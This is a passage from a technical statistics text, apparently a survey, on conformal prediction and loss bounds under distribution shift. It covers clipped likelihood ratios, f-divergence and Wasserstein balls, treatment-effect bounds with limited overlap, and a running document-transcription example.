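where 1_A is 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. Raising the coverage under Q_B by the bias 1 − μ therefore guarantees the original target under Q, even if the model misses every label outside the calibration support. At B = 10 with web forms, the raised target is 95%. The sets then cover at least 95% of the old forms, which are 95% of the total, so overall coverage is at least 90.25%.

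#### When a fitted ratio misses the uncovered mass

A fitted ratio may not average 1 − ε, which makes the estimated bias wrong. The KL-based method forces the average to be 1, as does the ratio network of Enabe and Provasi, which uses a hard constraint. If we fit the ratio in the web-form example this way and then clip it at 10, the estimated bias is 0 instead of 0.05. When P is known, Wang and Goel suggest requiring the average to be at most 1, which allows it to be 1 − ε.

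Least squares can hide uncovered mass without any such constraint. Suppose we are free to add a constant to each candidate before clipping it. At the best fit, a small change in that constant can't reduce the objective. If no fitted value is at zero, this condition makes the estimated bias on the fitting data equal to

(share of test inputs with ŵ = B) − B · (share of calibration inputs with ŵ = B).

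Web forms therefore count toward the estimated bias only if the fitted ratio reaches B on them. A model that ignores layout groups them with typed forms and gives both a ratio of 0.75. At B = 5, the estimated bias is then 0.045, compared with a true bias of 0.095.

The true bias is also the largest value of Q(A) − B · P(A) over all regions A of the input space. Any region we choose in advance gives a lower limit on the bias, and we can estimate that limit from counts. An upper limit requires knowing that no other region gives a larger value. For continuous inputs, we cannot get an upper limit from data alone, because at B = 1 it would be an upper limit on total variation, which the result of Hore and Barber rules out.

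### Choosing the clipping level

A low B makes the bias large and the prediction sets wide, while a high B makes the ratio hard to fit and lets a few examples dominate the threshold. One can choose B by cross-validation, but Wang and Goel warn that the least-squares objective is unstable when large weights are possible, so the selected B can change a lot from one data split to the next.

They propose adding a penalty of λB√(d/n) to the objective, where n is the sample size and d the number of parameters, and choosing the B with the lowest total. In simulations with two normal distributions in 200 dimensions, λ = 0.5 gave values of B close to the best ones for samples of 50 to 500. They found this λ by comparing the results with the true errors, which a practitioner can't do, so it may not work as well on other data.

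A limit on the chi-squared divergence also gives a starting point. Since (w − 2B)² is never negative, w − B is at most w²/(4B), and so

bias ≤ (1 + χ²)/(4B).

In the forms example, this guarantees a bias of at most 0.05 at B = 9.5, although B = 5 is enough.

For a known ratio, Pournaderi chooses B by minimising the total amount by which the target has to rise. The choice uses only unlabelled inputs, so it doesn't affect the validity of the guarantee. Combined with a fitted ratio, the procedure is as follows:

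1. Set the labelled calibration examples aside, and divide the unlabelled calibration inputs into three parts.
2. Use the first part and the unlabelled test inputs to fit a clipped ratio for each B on a grid, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50.
3. On the second part, estimate the bias for each B, and subtract it from the tolerated miss rate α. For this reduced miss rate, calculate the allowance for sampling error from the previous section.
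4. Choose the B with the smallest sum of bias and allowance. If every sum is α or more, no choice can certify the target with this much data.
5. On the third part, compute an upper confidence limit on the bias for the chosen B. Raise the target by this limit plus the allowance, and only then use the labelled scores to set the threshold.

If the ratio is fitted, the result also depends on the fit being close to w_B, and the procedure does not check this. If the estimated bias levels off above zero as B grows, some test inputs probably lie where calibration inputs are extremely rare or impossible, and raising B further will not reduce the bias.

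The best B depends on the amount of labelled data. In Pournaderi's subgroup example, where the ratio is 21 for about 1% of the test population, the procedure selects B = 5 with 2,000 labelled examples, B = 10 with 5,000 and no clipping with 20,000. Clipping adds little bias there because few test inputs have large ratios. In the forms example, damaged forms are 10% of test data, and clipping does not help even with only 1,000 labelled forms. At 95% confidence, the unclipped method needs an allowance of about 7.0 percentage points, while B = 5 needs about 8.8, of which 5.0 is for bias and 3.8 for sampling error.

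## Guaranteeing coverage for every shift within a chosen radius

Reweighting and clipping both need inputs from the test distribution. Before deployment there are none, so a practitioner can only choose a limit ρ on the size of the shift and ask for coverage under every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Cauchois and colleagues, whose 2020 paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2024, showed that split conformal prediction needs only a small change to provide this coverage. The threshold is still one of the sorted calibration scores, but a higher one, whose position depends only on the divergence f, the radius ρ and the tolerated miss rate α.

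### The worst-case quantile

Fix a threshold q, and let β be the probability under P of a score at or below q. Whether a score falls at or below q is a coin toss, which lands heads with probability β under P and some other probability z under Q. By the two-coin argument from the second section, every Q within the radius satisfies

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

Let g(β) be the smallest z that satisfies this inequality. Then g(β) is the lowest coverage that q can have under any Q in the ball. As with error rates, one distribution in the ball reaches this minimum.

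The threshold is safe if g(β) is at least 1 − α. Since g never decreases as β grows, we only need to find the largest β with g(β) ≤ 1 − α, which we call β*. The smallest safe threshold is then the β* quantile of the scores under P. We can compute β* without the scores, so the same level works for every model and every label-scoring method.

For chi-squared with f(t) = (t − 1)², the two-coin divergence is (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)), so g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)), or 0 if that is negative. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives a quadratic equation with the solution

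β* = [ 2(1 − α) + ρ + √(ρ² + 4ρα(1 − α)) ] / (2(1 + ρ)).

With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, the level rises from 0.90 to about 0.949. The worst distribution for this threshold makes every miss 1.97 times as likely.

The paper gives f as (t − 1)² but prints the formula with 2ρ in place of ρ. The printed version fits f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which the paper uses elsewhere, and it raises the level from 0.949 to 0.961 for the same ρ. Measuring the radius with (t − 1)² and applying the printed formula makes the sets larger than necessary. The opposite mistake is dangerous because it makes the sets too small. If the office measures 0.05 with ½(t − 1)² but uses the level 0.949, coverage can fall to 88%.

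The next table gives the level needed for 90% coverage under three divergences.

| Radius ρ | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.910 |
| 0.05 | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| 0.10 | 0.961 | 0.983 | all labels |
| 0.50 | 0.985 | 0.9997 | all labels |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.999998 | all labels |

In the forms example, setting the radius to the actual divergence requires a level of 0.991 for chi-squared and 0.994 for KL. For total variation, the actual distance is 0.200, and at that radius the prediction set must include every label.

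### Finite samples and shifts larger than the radius

With n calibration scores, the corrected threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)β*⌉-th smallest score. This is ordinary split conformal prediction with a miss rate of 1 − β*. With n = 99, α = 0.1 and a chi-squared radius of 0.05, the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. If ⌈(n + 1)β*⌉ exceeds n, the prediction set has to contain every label.

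The theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α whenever the true divergence is at most ρ. By the usual ranking argument, the threshold's average coverage under P is at least β*. For each calibration sample, coverage under Q is at least g of the coverage under P. Because g is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that average coverage under Q is at least g of the average coverage under P, which is at least g(β*) = 1 − α. Using position ⌈nβ*⌉ without the correction lowers coverage by at most about 0.14 percentage points in this example with n = 1,000.

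If the true divergence ρ′ exceeds ρ, the same argument still guarantees coverage, with g computed for ρ′ instead of ρ. For large n, the guaranteed coverage changes as follows.

| True chi-squared divergence | Ordinary threshold (level 0.90) | Threshold built for ρ = 0.05 (level 0.949) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.10 | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.20 | 76.6% | 85.1% |
| 0.50 | 68.8% | 79.4% |
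| 0.909 | 61.4% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the radius by a factor of two therefore lowers the guaranteed coverage by only two percentage points here. The guarantee falls to zero when the true divergence is about 18.7.

### Scores that the ball rules out

Cauchois and colleagues allow only divergences whose slope at infinity is infinite, such as KL and chi-squared, so no distribution in the ball can produce scores that are impossible under P. A threshold that covers every score under P therefore also covers every score under any Q in the ball. A slightly lower threshold is enough for 90% coverage, so β* stays below 1 for every finite ρ.

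For a large chi-squared radius, 1 − β* is close to α²/ρ, which gives a level of 0.9999 at ρ = 100. Under KL, 1 − β* shrinks exponentially with the radius, and a radius of 1 already requires about 570,000 calibration examples for a finite threshold. The calculation uses no scores beyond P's range, so a large radius can produce the set of all labels only because the calibration sample is too small to estimate such a high quantile.

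Suppose the true labels of 15% of test forms have scores higher than any that P can produce. Any threshold within P's range then covers at most 85% of test forms. With 20,000 calibration forms and a chi-squared radius of 100, the office would still get a finite threshold and a nominal guarantee of 90%. The guarantee does not apply because the true divergence is infinite, but the office cannot detect this from the calibration scores. New forms whose scores are distributed like the old ones would not invalidate the guarantee, because the ball is defined over distributions of scores.

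Total variation allows shifts that produce scores with zero probability under the original distribution. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) give the closed form g(β) = max(0, β − ρ) for this distance, so the required level is 1 − α + ρ. Equivalently, the ordinary threshold still guarantees coverage of 1 − α − ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses the total variation bound to decide when a solver can stop searching for better solutions.

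If the total variation radius is α or more, the prediction set must include every label, because the ball then contains distributions that move a share α of the probability beyond any finite threshold. The same happens for other f-divergences where f has a finite slope at infinity, once the radius is large enough to allow that shift. For squared Hellinger, that radius is 1 − √(1 − α), which is 0.051 for 90% coverage.

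### Choosing the radius from slices of the calibration data

Cauchois and colleagues choose ρ by looking for parts of the calibration data that the prediction sets cover badly. They argue that variation within the present data suggests how much future data might vary. A threshold that covers every subgroup well also covers any mixture of those subgroups well, as long as the subgroups themselves do not change.

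For numerical inputs, their main subgroups are slabs. A slab contains the inputs whose position along some direction lies between two limits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw many random directions in the input space.
2. For a candidate threshold, find the worst-covered slab in each direction among those that contain at least a share δ of the calibration data.
3. Choose the smallest threshold that gives these slabs coverage of at least 1 − α in all but a small, preset share of directions.
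4. Report the largest ρ whose worst-case quantile does not exceed this threshold.

Step 3 fixes the prediction sets. Step 4 determines which other shifts the same threshold still guarantees coverage under, including changes in the distribution of labels given the inputs.

The reported radius can be much smaller than the distance from P to the slices. Suppose the slices are form types, δ = 0.25, and covering 90% of handwritten forms requires a threshold that covers 94.9% of all calibration forms. If typed forms are already well covered, the procedure reports a chi-squared radius of 0.05. A distribution of only handwritten forms has a chi-squared divergence of 1/0.29 − 1 ≈ 2.4 from P, which puts it far outside the ball, so the threshold covers it only because the procedure checked that slice directly.

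The choice of δ matters just as much. Damaged forms make up 1% of the calibration data, so this search excludes them, even though they cause most of the increase in error in the forms example. Lowering δ to include them leaves few examples per slice. The theoretical error in the achieved coverage is proportional to √(V log n/(δn)), where V is the VC dimension of the slices, a measure of how flexibly they can divide the data. For slabs, V grows in proportion to the number of input features.

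Finding the worst slab over all directions is a hard non-convex problem, so the procedure samples directions. A shortcut is to use half of the data to fit a linear regression that predicts the calibration scores from the inputs. The fitted coefficients give a direction in which scores tend to rise, and the other half of the data determines the threshold that covers every large slab in that direction.

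The regression shortcut is a heuristic in general, but it finds the true worst direction under two strong conditions. One direction must be the worst at every threshold, and the input distribution must be symmetric in every direction after a linear rescaling. Normally distributed inputs satisfy both conditions if the noise in the label grows along a single direction.

Both methods search only slices of the calibration data, so they cannot detect a kind of input that P never produces. Cauchois and colleagues call how to choose the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work.

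### Experiments from 2020

On the nine regression datasets from the first section, Cauchois and colleagues fixed a chi-squared radius of 0.01, roughly the median divergence across all datasets and tilts. For a target of 95%, this radius moves the threshold to about the 96.8th percentile. Average coverage stayed above the target on five datasets where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen short: abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil. The method did not restore coverage on every dataset, which Cauchois and colleagues attribute to larger shifts in the remaining ones.

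The divergences for these five datasets were 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all larger than the radius, although the paper describes them as roughly in the expected range. For airfoil, whose divergence was 3.65, the theorem guarantees only about 63% coverage at the threshold used. Coverage was higher than guaranteed because tilting the inputs did not concentrate probability on the misses the way the worst-case distribution would.

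A simulation tested how the quality of the score affects the prediction intervals. The researchers took a linear regression with ten inputs and gradually rotated its coefficients away from the true ones, while shifting the mean of one input by two standard deviations. They set the radius by sampling 5,000 directions, with slices containing at least a third of the data. With the correct coefficients, the robust intervals were only slightly wider than the ordinary ones. As the coefficients became less accurate, ordinary conformal prediction lost much of its coverage, while the robust intervals kept theirs over a fairly wide range of rotations.

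The image experiments used shifts that nobody had designed. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the rest. They then tested it on the new CIFAR-10 test set (2,000 images) and the new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2 (10,000 images), both from the first section, and on 50,000 additional MNIST digits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the ImageNetV2 images against a target of 90%.

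The robust sets covered more of the new images than the ordinary sets did, whether the radius came from random directions, regression or a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. The paper reports that the robust sets restored valid coverage and were "not substantially larger" than the ordinary ones, but it shows the sizes only in plots. These results are encouraging, but the new test sets followed the original procedures, so the experiment does not test the method under a deliberate change of setting.

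### Learning a radius from past shifts

A past drop in coverage gives a lower limit on the radius that would have been needed. If coverage falls from β to z at a fixed threshold, the chi-squared divergence is at least (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)). If the original coverage equalled the nominal level, the divergence was at least 0.10 for the CIFAR-10 result and 0.11 for ImageNetV2. To guarantee 95% coverage at a radius of 0.10, a practitioner would need to set the threshold at the 98.7th percentile of the calibration scores. An organisation with labelled data from earlier deployments can repeat this calculation at several thresholds and for several past shifts, then choose a radius above the largest result, though the next shift may still be larger.

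*Beyond reweighting* examines shifts across multi-site replication studies, in which researchers repeat the same experiment in different places. The change in outcomes given the covariates was not negligible, but its size could be predicted from the observed shift in covariates. The paper argues that searching for the worst case within a bound on this change tends to produce extremely adversarial scenarios, but it limits its conclusions to settings where experimenters try to keep conditions the same and shifts are accidental.

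Without a relevant history, the choice of radius can be arbitrary. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a distance that also accounts for how far outcomes move, and compares its method with a chi-squared ball on perturbed images. The paper found no obvious way to choose the chi-squared radius and had to tune it empirically.

### Why a small unlabelled test sample cannot certify a radius

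Suppose the office has received 100 new forms but has not transcribed them. Without labels, the office can't use these forms to certify a radius for the joint distribution. It also can't use them to certify a finite chi-squared or KL radius for the inputs alone.

This holds because mixing a share η of inputs that P cannot produce into any Q inside the ball gives a distribution with infinite divergence from P. A sample of m inputs from the mixture still contains none of the new ones with probability (1 − η)^m. Mandap and colleagues state that, for any two distributions, the smallest possible sum of a test's two error probabilities is one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole samples. For Q and the mixture, this sum is at least (1 − η)^m. With 100 forms and η = 0.001, it is at least 0.90, compared with 1 for random guessing.

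A valid 95% upper confidence limit on the divergence must be infinite for at least 95% of samples from the mixture. It must also be infinite for at least 95% − mη of samples from Q itself, because the two sample distributions differ by at most mη in total variation. We can make η as small as we like, so the limit is infinite at least 95% of the time, even if Q equals P. This holds for any sample size, even if we know P exactly.

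Contamination this small hardly affects coverage, because a share η of new inputs can lower it by at most η. A practitioner could accept the infinite divergence and subtract a small η from the guarantee. But a small sample cannot rule out a much larger η. If none of 100 test forms is of a new kind, the share of new forms could still be about 3%, by the 3/n rule.

Total variation avoids the infinite limit when the inputs fall into a few known categories, but it still needs a lot of data. Suppose the office knows the shares of its three form types under P exactly and estimates the shares under Q from 100 new forms. A standard 95% confidence limit adds 0.155 to the estimated distance between the two sets of shares. This margin exceeds a tolerated miss rate of 10%, so the prediction sets must contain every label even if the estimated distance is zero. With 1,000 new forms, the margin falls to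 0.049.

### Reweighting the inputs and bounding only the change in labels

With enough unlabelled test inputs, a practitioner can estimate the input shift, so only the change in labels given inputs remains unidentified. A single f-divergence ball treats both changes as equally unknown. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, instead reweight the calibration data to account for the input shift and use an f-divergence ball only for the change in labels given inputs. They require the label distribution given x under Q to be within radius ρ of the one under P, for almost every input x.

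Their method runs weighted conformal prediction at the raised level β*. By the two-coin argument, coverage for each input x under the new labels is at least g applied to its coverage under the old labels. Averaging over the test inputs and using Jensen's inequality shows that overall coverage is at least g applied to the coverage under the new inputs and old labels. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees that this second coverage is at least β*, so overall coverage is at least 1 − α. The method reduces to ordinary weighted conformal prediction when ρ = 0, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when all weights are equal.

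In the redesigned-form example from the first section, the true test error is 0.110, but reweighting alone gives 0.090. The KL divergence between the old and new error rates on handwritten forms (10% and 15%) is 0.012, so we can set ρ = 0.012 and solve the two-coin equation starting from 0.090, which gives an upper bound of 0.138. A joint ball must also include the change in the mix of types, which takes a KL radius of 0.196 and gives a bound of 0.227.

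Ai and Ren compared the two approaches on simulated data with 50 normally distributed inputs, 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%. They changed the labels by making large residuals 1.59 times as likely and the rest 0.96 times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of 0.01. These ratios match the worst-case distribution for a 90% target at that radius, so the simulation is a demanding test of the method. At the true radius, the method's coverage was almost exactly 90%, while ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short.

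Intervals from the joint ball had coverage far above 90% and were often infinitely long. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their inputs plus the average divergence between their labels given the inputs. In the simulation with the largest input shift, the inputs contribute 0.64, so the joint radius is 0.65 and the required level is 0.99994. A finite threshold at that level requires about 17,000 calibration examples. The combined method needs a level of only 0.937 at the true radius.

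Three applications with a target of 80% gave similar results:

- Predicting whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000 a year, using calibration data from New York.
- Predicting how students who did not receive an educational intervention would have done with it. The outcomes were partly simulated, and the researchers hid two of the variables.
- Predicting people's willingness to share COVID-related headlines in a replication study of 1,583 participants, using data from the original study.

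In all three, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction undercovered and the joint ball overcovered. The combined method's coverage was close to 80% for a wide range of radii up to 0.04, with much smaller sets than the joint ball. This gain depends on a good estimate of the input ratio. The previous section bounded the lost coverage by half the average absolute error of the ratio, and that bound is now multiplied by the slope of g at β*. At a KL radius of 0.01 the slope is about 1.25, so an average error of 0.1 can lower coverage by 6.2 percentage points instead of 5.

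A second version of the method also estimates how likely each score is given the input. Its main error term is the product of the error in this estimate and the error in the estimated ratio, so that term is small if either estimate is very accurate. This helps when the ratio is hard to learn, although the ratio must still be bounded.

The requirement on ρ can be severe because it applies separately at almost every input. If labels change drastically for 1% of inputs and stay the same elsewhere, ρ must be large enough to cover the change at that 1%. The method also needs Q_X ≪ P_X, and for a divergence with a finite slope, it needs ρ to be small enough that g(1) is at least 1 − α. For total variation, Ai and Ren give this condition as α ≥ ρ/2, which matches f(t) = ∣t − 1∣, but with their stated definition, f(t) = ½∣t − 1∣, it should be α ≥ ρ.

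They suggest estimating ρ from a small labelled test sample if one is available, and otherwise showing how the prediction sets grow over a range of radii. That sample may be more useful for calibrating the threshold directly, because ordinary conformal prediction on test data needs no radius.

### A use in verification and planning

Engineers often calibrate a robot's predictions in a simulator and then run the robot in the real world. Zhao and colleagues use the raised quantile to check, during operation, whether a system is likely to meet a formal safety specification. They assume a limit on the f-divergence between the distributions of whole simulated and real trajectories, and by the data-processing inequality the same limit holds for any score computed from a trajectory. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) keeps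 this assumption.

Limiting the shift in whole trajectories can require far more calibration data than is available. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the noise in an aircraft's altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use, independently at each time step. The KL divergence is only 0.026 per step, but it adds up to 2.6 over 100 steps. At that radius, guaranteeing even 80% coverage would take more than six million calibration trajectories, and the example has 2,000. The score's distribution may shift much less than the trajectories' distribution, but using a smaller radius for the score requires a separate justification.

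*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) connects such a check to a controller. It enlarges the prediction region around a forecast trajectory to allow for an f-divergence shift, then finds the region's worst trajectory under the safety specification. If that trajectory violates the specification, the system triggers a safety override.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build robust regions into a motion planner. To keep the radius small, they train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration scores for the conditions the vehicle currently observes, such as traffic density, so that the radius has to cover only the gap between the synthetic and real scores. Each score is the largest scaled prediction error over all time steps and obstacles, so a single threshold covers the whole run.

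They tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and a coverage target of 90%. The ten test environments included five that the generative model had not seen in training. A planner that used calibration data from one fixed environment and never revised its first plan frequently violated the safety requirement. Synthetic scores without a robust allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, the planner met the coverage target in all ten environments and had almost no collisions.

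The theory allows f-divergences, but the experiments used a Wasserstein distance, which limits how far scores can move. The experiments don't show how well an f-divergence ball would have worked. Rahaman and colleagues also had to estimate the radius, using scores from the test environments when those scores were available. For conditions without such data, they propose pooling scores from the most similar known conditions. The safety guarantee then depends on how similar those conditions are.

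## Bounding performance when some test data lie outside the support

In the extended forms example, 5% of the test forms are web forms, so the test error could be anywhere between 0.0855 and 0.1355. No method can narrow this range without further information. The test error is 0.0855 if the model reads every web form correctly and 0.1355 if it misreads every one, with P, the test mix and the error rates on the three old kinds the same in both cases. The labelled calibration forms and the unlabelled test forms also have the same distribution in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two.

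In general, if the loss lies between 0 and M and the uncovered mass is ε, the test losses in two such worlds can differ by Mε. Suppose a method produces an interval that contains the true test loss at least 95% of the time in each world. Since the data look the same in both worlds, the interval must contain both losses at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least Mε wide. Any single estimate has an average error of at least Mε/2 in one of the worlds, which is 2.5 percentage points for the forms.

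Collecting more calibration data or more unlabelled test inputs does not change this gap. Assuming covariate shift does not change it either because, as Chen and Xia pointed out, P does not constrain the labels of inputs it never produces. Narrowing the interval requires either some labels for the new data or an assumption that connects the new data to the old.

### The split bound

Without any such assumption, we can still reweight the covered part and allow for the worst on the rest:

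E_P[w · ℓ] ≤ E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[w · ℓ] + Mε.

The reweighted average equals the covered outcomes' contribution to the test loss, and the uncovered outcomes add between 0 and Mε. They add exactly 0 in one of the two worlds above and exactly Mε in the other, so the bound is sharp.

To use the bound, the office needs to know four things:

- The ratio for each old kind of form, without normalisation. If the software divides the weights by their sum, the office has to multiply its estimate by 1 − ε, which turns 0.090 back into 0.0855.
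- An upper limit on ε. Suppose the office sorts 1,000 test forms and finds 50 web forms. A 95% upper confidence limit on their share is about 6.3%, and the upper end of the interval becomes 0.937 · 0.090 + 0.063 = 0.147.
- The largest loss on the new outcomes. For error rates this is 1, but for correction times it was 60 minutes, which the calibration data did not reveal.
- That labels given inputs have not changed on the old kinds.

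Sorting by kind works here because the office can recognise a web form. For continuous inputs, the limit on ε has to come from knowledge of how the data were generated.

The split also makes the divergence bounds usable again. The KL divergence between the full test mix and P is infinite, but the covered part alone has a divergence of 0.191 and an error bound of 0.224. Adding the worst case for web forms gives an overall bound of 0.95 · 0.224 + 0.05 = 0.263, slightly below all the finite bounds for the full mix.

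#### The same idea for treatment effects

Medical researchers face this problem when some patients always or never receive a treatment. They want to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received the treatment and the average outcome if nobody did. For the first average, they have outcomes only from treated patients. These patients correspond to the calibration data, and the whole population corresponds to the test data. The likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to the propensity score π(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment, so the ratio is infinite where π(x) is 0.

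The standard response is to drop such patients and report the effect for the others, which answers a different question. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, keep the original question and bound the answer. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a threshold c, they compute

ψ(c) = E[ μ₁ · 1(π > c) − μ₀ · 1(π < 1 − c) ],

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average outcomes with and without treatment for patients with given characteristics, and 1(·) is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The true effect then lies between ψ(c) − Pr(π ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + Pr(π ≤ c). If ψ is 0.08, 2% of patients always receive the treatment and 3% never do, the effect is between 0.06 and 0.11. The width of the interval is the total share of patients without overlap.

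This interval can exclude zero, as it does here, so it can show that a treatment has an effect. Worst-case bounds for unmeasured confounding, where hidden factors may influence both treatment and outcome for every patient, always include zero. The new bounds, however, assume that researchers have measured all common causes of treatment and outcome.

The threshold c need not be zero. Raising it treats patients with very small or very large scores as if they had no overlap, which widens the interval but removes the largest weights. The forms example has the same trade-off. If we treat damaged forms as uncovered too, the covered contribution falls to 0.0475 and the uncovered share rises to 0.145, so the upper end becomes 0.1925 instead of 0.1355. But the reweighted average then has a much smaller standard error. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives these upper limits:

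| Calibration forms | Damaged forms reweighted | Damaged forms treated as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.241 | 0.231 |
| 1,000 | 0.169 | 0.205 |

With fewer than about 140 calibration forms, it is better to give up on the damaged ones. (The limits for 100 forms are rough, since such a sample contains only one damaged form on average.)

Choosing the threshold that gives the narrowest interval would make the stated confidence level too high. Susmann and colleagues correct for this with a bootstrap that gives intervals valid for a whole grid of thresholds at once. They also replace the sharp cut-offs at c and 1 − c with smooth functions that never exceed them, which makes the bounds easier to estimate and can only widen the interval. In their simulations with poor overlap, their intervals were shorter and covered the true effect more reliably than conventional ones.

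### Assuming that performance changes gradually

If the model reads typed forms well, we might expect it to read similar web forms well too. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) derive a bound from this expectation in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They study off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new rule for choosing actions would do from data collected under an old rule. If the old rule never took an action that the new rule would take, the data contain no outcomes for that action to reweight.

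They estimate the covered part by reweighting, as in the split bound. For the rest, they assume that the average outcome μ(x) is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most L · d(x, x′) between any two inputs at distance d(x, x′). Each covered input x′ then limits the average outcome at an uncovered input x:

μ(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x′) + L · d(x, x′).

The tightest upper limit at x is the smallest upper limit that any covered input gives, and the tightest lower limit is the largest lower limit. Khan and colleagues first write the problem as a linear program with one unknown for each uncovered input. The unknowns don't interact because, by the triangle inequality, a limit derived through another uncovered input is never tighter than one derived directly from a covered input. Each input's limits can therefore be computed with a simple formula instead of a solver. The assumption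 concerns average outcomes because individual outcomes are noisy and can differ greatly between nearly identical inputs.

Suppose the office scores each kind of form by how hard it is for a person to read: 0 for web forms, 1 for typed, 3 for handwritten and 6 for damaged. Typed forms are the nearest old kind to web forms and have an error rate of 2%, so the error rate on web forms is at most 0.02 + L. The lower limit is zero for every L in the table.

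| Slope limit L | Highest error rate on web forms | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12% | 0.0915 |
| 0.27 | 29% | 0.1000 |
| 0.50 | 52% | 0.1115 |
| 0.98 or more | 100% | 0.1355 |

A small L makes the interval much narrower, while a large L leaves the split bound unchanged. L is at least 0.10, because the error rate in the calibration data rises by 0.30 over the three units between handwritten and damaged forms. The calibration data don't set an upper limit on L, because the slope could be steeper where there are no data.

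The scale can also be wrong. The model may misread a web form that a person can read easily, because its boxes are in different places. A scale of legibility would put web forms next to typed ones, giving a bound of 0.0915 for L = 0.10 when the true error could be 0.1355. Khan and colleagues advise using domain knowledge to choose the inputs and the distance. In tests on two partly simulated datasets, their bounds contained the true value and were tighter than bounds that did not assume smoothness.

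### Letting probability move

The smoothness bound requires the likelihood ratio on the covered part. When the ratio is unknown, we can instead limit how far probability moves. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn P into Q. It stays finite even when Q puts probability outside the support of P, as long as the average distance to the new outcomes is finite.

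Gao and Kleywegt prove a dual formula for the worst average loss within a Wasserstein radius θ:

sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W₁(Q, P) ≤ θ } = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λθ + E_P[ sup over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ d(z, z′)) ] },

where z is an outcome drawn from P. In the dual for f-divergences, the adversary changes how likely each calibration outcome is. Here the adversary moves each outcome z to the worst place z′, at a price of λ per unit of distance. If P is a list of N data points and a worst distribution exists, it needs at most N + 1 points: all but one of the data points move as a whole, and the remaining one may split in two.

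If the loss is L-Lipschitz, setting λ = L removes any gain from moving, and the bound becomes

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + Lθ.

For the forms, we use each kind's error rate as the loss. On the legibility scale, W₁ between the calibration mix and the test mix with web forms is 0.655. With L = 0.10, the transport bound is 0.047 + 0.0655 = 0.1125, compared with 0.0915 for the smoothness bound under the same assumption. The difference comes from the old kinds. The transport bound allows the error rate to rise at the steepest permitted slope from typed to handwritten forms, although the office knows the actual error rates on both.

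The formula μ + Lθ does not apply directly when the loss is 0 for a correct output and 1 for an error, because no finite L bounds the slope of a loss that jumps. The dual still holds, and the worst-case distribution comes from moving outcomes the model handles correctly to the nearest ones it gets wrong, starting with the shortest moves. If tiny changes to an image are enough to make the model fail, even a small radius allows an error rate near 100%.

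#### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

A Wasserstein radius limits only the average distance that outcomes move, so it treats a large move by a few outcomes like a small move by many. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) limit the two kinds of move separately, using a distance r and a share ρ. A distribution lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball if we can reach it from P by moving every outcome by at most r, and then moving a share of at most ρ anywhere. The first step could represent sensor noise, and the second a small group of completely new cases.

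If r = 0, only the second step remains and the ball is a total variation ball of radius ρ. If ρ = 0, no outcome may move further than r. The jammed sensor from the first section is an example of the second case. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 0.5, but one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any reading by more than 0.25. Aolaritei and colleagues present allowing uncovered mass as an advantage over f-divergences in general. It is an advantage over KL and chi-squared, but total variation, one of their own special cases, already allows it.

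The two parameters can substitute for each other. As r grows, a smaller share of the test forms must be moved farther than r on the legibility scale.

| Distance r | Share ρ that must move further |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0 |

For prediction sets, we need the effect on the score. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, the ball around P becomes a ball around the score distribution with distance kr and the same share ρ. The worst-case threshold for a tolerated miss rate α is then

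(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the scores under P) + kr,

and a threshold q has a worst-case coverage equal to the coverage of q − kr under P, minus ρ. For a miss rate of 10%, total variation alone gives no finite threshold for the forms. With r = 2, the quantile is 0.985 and the threshold is finite, at the price of adding 2k. This calculation assumes that every kind of form carries the same mix of entries, and that copying an entry onto another kind changes its score by at most k per unit on the scale.

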